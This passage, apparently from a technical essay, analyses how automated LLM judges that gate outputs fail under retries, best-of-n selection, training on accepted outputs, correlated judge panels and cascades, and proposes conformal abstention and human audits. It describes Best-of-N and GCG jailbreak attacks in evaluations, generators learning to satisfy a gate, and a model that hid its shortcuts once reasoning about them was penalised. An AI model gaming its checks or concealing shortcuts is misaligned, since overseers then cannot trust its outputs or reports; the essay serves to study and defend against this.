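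Iyengar also found that the best threshold depends on the number of attempts. With one attempt per software fault, a judge with a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of faults fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected some correct repairs and the generator could not try again. His method used no judge for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. But his measure counts delivering nothing the same as delivering a wrong answer. For a gate on medical advice, delivering nothing is usually much better, so having only one attempt is not a good enough reason to remove the judge.

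*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that the gap between automatic and manual marking persisted as the number of samples grew. False positives were also more common on harder benchmarks.

Stroebl and colleagues consider false rejections less serious than false accepts, because the generator can keep trying until a good candidate passes. But retrying does not help if the judge rejects the form in which the generator always writes. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a standard marking program for mathematics that marks correct answers wrong if they lack the phrase "The answer is". A model that never uses the phrase would be marked wrong on every attempt.

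Stroebl and colleagues tested only code, while Iyengar tested code, mathematics and science. The precision limit applies equally to entailment and paraphrase judges, because its derivation uses only p, t and f. The effect of more attempts on a pipeline depends on its mix of tasks. A developer can measure this effect by recording the attempt on which each text passed, then labelling separate samples of texts accepted early and late.

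### Choosing the candidate with the highest score

In best-of-n selection, a system generates n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, instead of stopping at the first acceptance. That candidate may have the highest score because it is good or because the judge overrated it.

Let the score be S = Q + E, where Q is true quality and E is the judge's error. Suppose the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero. Then the expected quality of a candidate with score S is

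S × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E)).

If the variances are equal, choosing the highest-scoring candidate still raises quality, but on average by only half as much as it raises the score. With both variances equal to 1, the highest-scoring of 10 candidates has an average score of 2.18 and an average quality of 1.09. For the highest-scoring of 1,000, the figures are 4.58 and 2.29.

In experiments, quality can fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, selected texts by the smaller models' scores and then checked them with the large one. The true score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n selection, the change fitted

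R = d(α − βd), with d² = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Here d measures how far selection has moved the texts from the generator's usual output, and α and β depend on the judge. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For example, if the score peaked when picking the best of 10 texts, the gain would be gone by about the best of 740. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000 and found that it also predicted results up to n = 60,000.

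Normally distributed independent error cannot explain the decline in quality, because with such error quality would always rise with the score. One possible cause is that extreme selection finds unusual texts on which the judge is systematically wrong. Larger reward models and more training data improved the results. A larger generator did not make the decline much worse.

The effect of selecting texts by score also depends on how the judge's errors are distributed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are much more common than in a normal one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavier tails, the expected quality of texts above a score threshold returns to the ordinary average as the threshold rises. A very high score then almost always comes from a huge error, so selecting for it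 doesn't improve quality. If errors are sufficiently light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, expected quality instead keeps rising with the threshold.

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, and most of their evidence suggested light tails. The upper limit of 1 on an entailment probability does not protect best-of-n selection, because converting unlimited scores to a scale from 0 to 1 preserves their order and the same candidate is selected.

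More training data allows more selection, but the benefit grows slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated this kind of experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the standard and up to 300,000 training comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is d² in the formula above. Ten times as much data therefore supports roughly ten times as many candidates. If every comparison is relevant to every prompt, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the theoretical limit on the gain by only about 11%.

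Whether the highest-scoring candidate is a better choice than a random accepted one depends on how precise the judge is at the top of its range. Iyengar found that selecting by a score that combined several judges and reward models gave a correct answer for 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% when selecting by accept-or-reject verdicts. On GPQA, the combined score gave a correct answer for only about 43% of problems, which was worse than a single judge call. For the paraphrase judge of Pinneri and Louizos, 92% of pairs with a score of 0.98 or more were good. That result came from unselected pairs, so it may not hold for the best-scoring of 100 rewrites.

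### How errors add up over a document

Suppose a gate checks each claim in a document and stops the document if any claim fails. If the judge wrongly rejects each supported claim with probability r, independently, the gate stops a document of m supported claims with probability 1 − (1 − r)ᵐ.

| Claims in the document | Sound documents stopped, r = 3% | Sound documents stopped, r = 10.5% |
|---|---|---|
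| 1 | 3% | 11% |
| 5 | 14% | 43% |
| 20 | 46% | 89% |

The last column uses the false-reject rate of decision model A in the GauntletScore comparison. To stop no more than 5% of sound 20-claim documents, a judge would need a false-reject rate of about 0.26% per claim. If false rejections cluster in the same documents, the judge would stop fewer documents, because several false rejections in one document stop only that document.

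A developer who sees half of all sound documents stopped will probably add retries, and retries favour documents with fewer claims. Suppose the generator writes equal numbers of sound 5-claim and 20-claim documents, and the judge wrongly rejects each sound claim with probability r = 3%. Of the documents that pass on the first attempt, 61% have 5 claims. Leaving out a warning can make a document easier to accept, and a source check would not detect the omission because the remaining claims are all supported.

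Rewriting only the rejected sentences avoids discarding the whole document, but it gives each claim its own retry loop. If 99% of the claims accepted this way are supported, 18% of 20-claim documents will contain at least one unsupported claim. If 95% are supported, 64% of such documents will.

The chance of a false accept can also grow when a judge compares one claim with many passages and keeps the highest score. If each irrelevant passage has an independent 1% chance of appearing to support the claim, 100 passages give a 63% chance of a false accept, the same as 100 retries.

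### How retries inflate attack results

Attack tests often use the same loop. The attacker sends many versions of a harmful request, and the test records a success if a judge labels any response harmful, so one false positive is enough to make a failed attack count as a success.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked such verdicts against human labels. The researchers chose 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and used five attack methods on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. One attack, Best-of-N, tried each request up to 10,000 times, randomly changing its characters each time. Another, GCG-REINFORCE, used a judge's feedback to search for text to add to the request.

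A judge called StrongREJECT first scored every response, and outside labellers then rated only those it had scored as harmful, from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. A response that tried to comply counted as harmful even if its instructions would not have worked. When the researchers reviewed 90 labels, they agreed with the labellers 95% of the time on whether a response was harmful.

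StrongREJECT had flagged all the labelled responses, but the paper's counts imply that only about 22% were harmful. It lists 1,437 responses as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, which add up to the 6,642 labels given in the abstract and match the total of the two labelling rounds. The paper prints the shares as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, which appear to be swapped. It also states that the number of responses falls with each step from rating 1 to rating 5, so ratings 3 to 5 could hold at most 60% of the responses, and the harmful share cannot be 78%.

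To correct for the judge's false positives, the researchers multiplied each reported attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its positives that people confirmed. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks and the lowest corrected one. Best-of-N makes so many attempts that even a low false-positive rate produces many apparent successes. The correction is approximate because precision varies between requests. It also can't account for successful attacks that StrongREJECT missed, since nobody labelled the responses it rated safe.

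Four other judges then assessed 2,746 of these responses, half harmful and half harmless, and their average accuracy was only slightly better than guessing. HarmBench's judge was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct requests and 58% of those from the larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold did not solve the problem. On Llama's responses, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG, a related attack that does not use a judge's feedback.

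The claim that judges perform near chance applies only to responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged. This filtering removed most clear refusals, which are easy to classify, and kept StrongREJECT's false positives, which may mislead similar judges. Suppose 9,000 of an attack's 10,000 responses are refusals that a judge always recognises. If the judge is right on 54% of the remaining 1,000, its overall accuracy is 95.4%. The low accuracy on flagged responses still matters for attack tests, because false successes come from that group.

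The judges tended to make the same mistakes. For some requests, they agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. The researchers also tested each judge on responses that all the other judges had gotten wrong. Three judges' accuracy fell from 51–59% on the full set to 17–30% on these responses. If the judges' errors were independent, accuracy would have stayed about the same.

The researchers propose two ways to make attack tests more reliable. One is to keep only the requests that judges assess more accurately. Keeping the 41 easiest raised average accuracy to 70%, from a baseline the paper gives as 57% in one place and 53% in another. This may help when comparing attacks, but it removes the cases on which a deployed gate is most likely to fail.

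Their other proposal is to collect several positive verdicts for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each positive has an independent 22% chance of being correct, the chance of getting at least one correct positive rises from 22% with one verdict to 71% with five and 92% with ten. The gain would be smaller if the positives shared errors. Collecting more positives doesn't help a gate that delivers a single text unless someone can identify a correct one.

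Requiring several positives protects against false positives only if the number of attempts is limited. Suppose a model never complies with a request and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its refusals. In 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one false positive is 63%, but the chance of at least three is only 8%. In 10,000 attempts, the judge would produce about 100 false positives, so an attack could reach almost any small required number of positives without getting a harmful response.

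### Training on accepted outputs

Developers also use judges to select training data, generating many outputs and training a model on those the judge accepts. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies the same precision formula to show that wrong examples are more likely to pass where the generator is weak. Stroebl and colleagues suggest that this could limit the training of reasoning models, but they did not test it.

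How the developer collects the examples can make the problem worse. Suppose half of the generator's outputs are good on an easy task and 1% are good on a hard one, and the judge accepts every good output and 5% of bad ones. If the developer generates 100 outputs for each task and keeps everything the judge accepts, about 13% of the training examples will be bad. If the developer instead keeps generating until each task has ten accepted examples, the share rises to 44%, because half the examples now come from the hard task, where most accepted outputs are bad.

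*NOVA* (2026) analyses systems that store accepted discoveries and use them to guide later generation. If the judge's false-accept rate stays fixed while valid discoveries become rarer over repeated rounds, invalid items can enter the store faster than new valid ones. For example, if 1% of candidates are new and valid and the judge accepts 90% of those, this happens whenever it accepts more than about 0.9% of invalid candidates.

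Training can also make a gate stop filtering without any visible fault. Suppose 5% of a generator's outputs are good, and the judge accepts 90% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones. It then accepts 9% of all outputs, and 49% of those are good. If the generator learned to reproduce the accepted outputs exactly, a deterministic judge would accept everything it wrote. The share of good outputs would have risen from 5% to 49%, but the gate could no longer improve it. A developer who looked only at the acceptance rate would see it rise from 9% to 100% and would not see that about half the outputs were still bad.

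A penalty can also change what a model reveals without improving what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that penalised written reasoning about shortcuts. The penalty reduced the use of related terms by 61%, but the share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The drop in related terms therefore does not show that the model took fewer shortcuts.

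To find out whether training has improved a generator, the developer needs human labels or another check that was not used to select the training data. Stroebl and colleagues could identify the faulty programs only because they had a second, larger set of tests. If they had used the original tests both to select programs and to score them, every accepted program would have counted as correct.

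## Adding second judges, abstention and human audits

Adding a second judge catches more bad texts only if it rejects some that the first one accepts. Suppose two judges each accept 5% of bad texts, and the gate requires both to accept. If their errors are independent, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of bad texts get through. If the second judge repeats 40% of the first one's false accepts, 0.05 × 0.40 = 2% get through, eight times as many. Requiring both judges to accept also blocks more good texts than using one judge. If each wrongly rejects 10% of good texts and these errors are independent, the gate rejects 19%.

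### How much real judges overlap

Do Rosario and Atef gave Jev and GPT-6 Astra the same 495 claims, so their published counts are also enough to calculate how the two would perform as a pair.

| Rule | Unsupported claims accepted (of 198) | Supported claims rejected (of 297) |
|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 46 (23.2%) | 54 (18.2%) |
| Astra alone | 28 (14.1%) | 79 (26.6%) |
| Both must accept | 24 (12.1%) | 91 (30.6%) |

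Astra also accepted 24 of the 46 unsupported claims that Jev accepted, or 52%. If their errors had been independent, both judges would have accepted only six or seven of the unsupported claims. A developer who already uses Astra and adds Jev would stop four more unsupported claims but also reject 12 more supported ones.

Larger panels run into the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families label 1,000 MultiNLI items from ChaosNLI, and counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of the 100 human raters. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of k judges is worth about

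k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Here φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/φ, or 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On SNLI the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points.

Some of this overlap may come from the labels, because judges that share a stricter standard than the crowd will all look wrong on the same items. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. Choosing one model per family did not help either. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a somewhat larger benefit from mixing families when labelling product data, where errors correlated at 0.34 across families and 0.53 within them. Its panel of 21 judge configurations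 was worth about 2.6 votes, although it outperformed each of its members.

Weighting judges by how often they agree with the others can remove a broken judge, but it makes a shared error worse. In *CoEval* (2026), five judges with the same systematic error outnumbered four good ones, received all the weight and reversed the ranking.

A panel is more useful for finding the items that a person should review. Kohli's nine judges were right on 90.9% of the items on which they were unanimous and 63.1% of the others. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), which assesses the safety of AI agents' actions, a panel of five matched the reference label on 84 of 86 unanimous items. Where only a majority of the panel agreed, the best single judge matched the label on 60.7% of items. People would have a lot to review, since the judges disagreed on about two thirds of the items in both studies. Unanimous verdicts also contain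 more errors than they would if the judges were independent. Kohli's judges were wrong on 9.1% of unanimous items, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

Requiring confidence as well as agreement lowers the error rate further. Hobbs and Hinson report that in the GauntletScore test, two decision models were both highly confident that the document supported the claim in 5,911 cases, and were right in 5,837 of them. The 74 errors are about 1% of all unsupported claims in the benchmark. But a gate that let through only these 5,911 claims would have blocked roughly three quarters of the supported claims.

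### Filtering paraphrases, and one model in two roles

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, needed rewordings that ask exactly the same question as the original. GPT-4.1-mini wrote them, and a program discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini and an NLI classifier then both had to accept each remaining rewording. The classifier had to find entailment in both directions with a probability of at least 0.75. When people checked about 1,250 of the pairs, their agreement with the filter ranged from 92.4% on GSM8K's school mathematics questions to 98.0% on TruthfulQA.

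Faghih and colleagues then required a second language model to accept each rewording as well, which raised agreement on GSM8K to about 97.7%. The number of rewordings kept per question fell from 8.44 to 7.30 with GPT-5 as the second judge, and to 4.37 with GPT-5.4-mini. If the 97.7% applies to both versions, each removed about half a bad rewording per question, but GPT-5 also discarded 0.7 good ones and GPT-5.4-mini discarded 3.5. Where rewordings are easy to produce, even losing 3.5 good ones per question may be acceptable.

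Adding GPT-5 made the filter stricter and also changed some of the study's results. GPT-4.1-mini's answer to the original wording differed from its majority answer across rewordings on 2.66% of questions before the change and 1.35% after. For the weakest models, this share hardly changed. Faghih and colleagues conclude that their findings do not depend on the filter. That is fair for the overall pattern, but faulty rewordings may have caused about half of the small instability they first measured in GPT-4.1-mini.

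That model had judged its own rewordings, so it may have missed its own mistakes, as Qwen may have in Pinneri and Louizos's filter. Frank and Afli (2025) faced the same risk in *PTEB*, a test of embedding models on reworded text. They chose Gemma 3 27B as their judge because its similarity ratings correlated best with people's, then also used it to write the paraphrases. As a check, they had three other models rate Gemma's paraphrases.

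| Judge | Average rating of Gemma's paraphrases (0 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.26 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.68 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.52 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.22 |

Gemma did not rate its own paraphrases unusually highly, and it gave higher ratings to those of gpt-oss and Qwen. This is good evidence against simple favouritism but weaker evidence about shared blind spots, because the other judges may miss the same changes of meaning, and an average of 4.26 can include some bad paraphrases. Frank and Afli also had people rate 50 pairs in each of several other languages, and they set the minimum acceptable average at 3, which is a lenient standard for sameness of meaning. All the judges were less reliable on longer texts. Their average correlation with human ratings was above 0.80 for texts under ten words and 0.64 for those of 20 or more, so a developer should run such cross-checks on texts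 as long as the pipeline's own.

### Escalating from a cheap judge to a costly one

A cascade sends every item to a cheap judge, then sends the items that the cheap judge is unsure about to an expensive judge, whose verdict is final. Its main benefit is lower cost. Do Rosario and Atef simulated a cascade that kept Jev's verdict when Jev was confident and otherwise used Astra's.

| System | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims accepted | Cost per thousand claims |
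|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| Cascade, 30% escalated | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |
| Astra alone | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |

The cascade cost a third as much as Astra, and the differences in balanced accuracy were well within what chance could produce. But escalating 31% of claims at random cost $2.81 and scored 73.4%, also statistically indistinguishable from Astra. The saving therefore came from escalating only a share of the claims, not from using confidence to choose them. Confidence-based escalation scored 0.7 to 2.5 points higher than random escalation at all six shares tested, but the sample was too small to establish that the advantage was real.

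One reason for the weak signal is that Jev's confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones less well (AUROC 0.72) than its probability separates supported claims from unsupported ones (0.87). Escalation also has limited room to help, because Astra was right on only 34 of the 100 claims Jev got wrong, and was wrong on 41 claims Jev got right.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found a stronger overlap in errors on a different task, scoring texts against written criteria. Language models repeated 96.0% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Even with thresholds optimized using the correct answers, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points.

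However, in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a cascade from Jev to GPT-6, with an escalation threshold fixed in advance, was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone on 1,610 new pairs of texts, at 41% of the fee. Random escalation would on average give an accuracy between those of the two judges, so a cascade that beats the better judge is probably escalating the right cases. Jev was less accurate than GPT-6 mainly where the judge had to work out the answer, as in mathematics and code, and its confidence distinguished these cases from the rest. Confidence was a weaker signal on pairs whose style was designed to mislead, which is a concern for any gate that faces an opponent.

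For a gate, a more serious weakness of the usual cascade is that a confident false accept never reaches the costly judge. The developer can instead escalate every acceptance and treat the cheap judge's rejections as final. On the 495 claims, this gives the same verdicts as requiring both judges to accept, and 12.1% of unsupported claims get through. Jev, the cheap judge, accepted 58% of the claims, so the cost would be roughly $5.26 per thousand. This approach is about 40% cheaper than Astra alone and lets slightly fewer unsupported claims through, but it rejects 12 more supported claims.

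Pishehvar and colleagues, who studied escalation from a small answering model to a large one, describe several ways in which a signal can look better than it is:

- **It may only track difficulty.** On synthetic arithmetic, disagreement among the small model's answers predicted its mistakes well, but so did a rule that counted digits and operations without running a model. On GSM8K the signal was useful, improving accuracy over random escalation by up to nine points at the same cost.
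- **It may predict the wrong thing.** A signal can find the small model's mistakes without finding those the large model would correct. The hardest questions defeat both.
- **The larger model may have nothing to add.** On questions about obscure facts, neither model knew the answer.
- **The signal itself costs money.** If it needs k samples from the small model and the system escalates a share r of questions, routing saves money only when the large model costs more than k/(1 − r) times as much per answer. With ten samples and 30% escalated, that is 14.3 times.

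They also correctly predicted that a signal that needs less compute, based on similar past questions, would fail on a new dataset, where its AUROC fell from 0.908 to 0.518.

The threshold should be chosen on separate claims from those used for scoring. Do Rosario and Atef found that the cascade's accuracy appeared 1.7 points higher when they used the same claims for both. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) warns that developers can also accidentally fit a panel's members and their order to a small audit set.

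### Abstaining with a guarantee

A gate can also abstain. At the strictest setting that Do Rosario and Atef report, Jev judged 35% of the claims and accepted only 2.1% of the unsupported ones among them. That figure describes one sample, but conformal methods can use a labelled sample to give a guarantee about new cases, without assuming that the judge's scores are calibrated.

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied the idea to the claims in a model's answer. The version in Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, works as follows:

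1. Collect n questions that nobody used to build the system, have the generator answer them, split each answer into claims, and label every claim true or false.
2. Score every claim with the judge.
3. For each question, find the lowest cut-off that would remove all the false claims. This is the score of the highest-scoring false claim.
4. Choose a tolerated error rate α. Sort the n cut-offs and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
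5. In use, delete every claim that does not score above this cut-off. If none is left, the system abstains.

The probability that all the remaining claims are true is then at least 1 − α. With 99 labelled questions and α = 10%, the developer takes the 90th smallest cut-off. If the new question resembles the old ones, the cut-off it needs is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions before, between or after the 99 existing cut-offs, so the chosen cut-off has a 90% chance of being high enough. For α = 1%, the method needs at least 99 labelled questions, because no cut-off is strict enough with fewer.

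An empty answer counts as a success under this guarantee. Suppose α is 10% and the filter empties 60 of every 100 answers. Up to 10 of the 40 answers that users see could then contain a false claim without breaking the guarantee, which is a quarter of them. Chen and colleagues found that strict targets did produce many empty answers, and that small entailment classifiers matched or beat prompted language models as scorers with less than a hundredth of the computation.

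The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, meaning that the new case could have been any of the labelled cases. When Chen and colleagues set the cut-off using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to another model's answers, accuracy could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. Accuracy also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding the right share of false claims to the calibration data restored accuracy but left many more answers empty, and developers rarely know the right share in advance.

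Retries break the assumption even if the questions stay the same. The labelled answers were first attempts, but a loop delivers whichever attempt passes, and each retry gives a false claim another chance to get past the cut-off. One repair is to fix the number of attempts, generate that many answers to every calibration question, and in step 3 use each question's highest-scoring false claim across all its answers. This raises the cut-off, but the guarantee then covers whichever answer the loop delivers. The guarantee still fails if the generator has been retrained since calibration or gets feedback that it did not get during calibration.

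In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), coverage fell from 90% to 74% when the model saw that other models had unanimously given a wrong answer, so judges on a panel should not see each other's verdicts.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, combine abstention with a cascade. A weaker judge predicts which of two answers people would prefer and passes the pair to a stronger judge if it is not confident enough. If no judge is confident enough, the system abstains. The confidence thresholds guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people. On a set of comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement, the cascade guaranteed more than 80% agreement while deciding almost 80% of the pairs. That level of agreement may be enough for ranking models, but a gate that gets one verdict in five wrong would rarely be acceptable. The method also assumes that people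 disagree with the judge less often as its confidence rises, and *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* points out that this assumption can fail in practice.

### An audit routine

All these safeguards rely on labels that go out of date, so someone has to keep checking what the gate accepts. Another judge cannot do all of this checking. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, even the best method of correcting its verdicts cannot reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

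A workable routine has five parts:

1. **Sample accepted items at random every week.** Reviewers should apply the gate's written standard without seeing the judge's score, and two of them should label each item independently. A smaller sample of rejected items measures false rejects.
2. **Cap the retries**, and lower the cap if items accepted on late attempts turn out worse than those accepted early.
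3. **Keep one judge out of the loop.** The generator never receives its verdicts, and nobody uses it to set thresholds or select training data. If the gate accepts more and more while this judge accepts a falling share of the same items, the generator has probably learned to satisfy the gate. A steady share proves little, because the two judges may share errors.
4. **Refresh the test set.** Add newly discovered failures, but keep them apart from the random sample, because they would distort its error rate. Retire items once someone has used them to adjust the prompt or threshold.
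5. **Decide in advance what halts the gate.** Otherwise the people who want to keep the system running will decide after they have seen the errors.

Suppose the team reviews 300 accepted items a week and stops automatic acceptance if it finds five or more errors.

| True error rate | Chance of a halt in a given week |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 2% | 72% |
| 3% | 95% |

A gate with a true error rate of 0.5% would halt by mistake about once a year, and one that had deteriorated to 3% would almost certainly halt within two weeks. A trigger at three errors would react sooner but cause more false alarms. Waiting for several errors is too slow for the worst ones, so a single accepted item that could seriously injure someone should also halt the gate. An unannounced change in a hosted judge should halt it too, and the team can detect such a change by rerunning a fixed set of items every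 day.

While the gate is halted, items go to human reviewers or the system declines to answer. The team should restart the gate only after a new random sample from the repaired pipeline passes.
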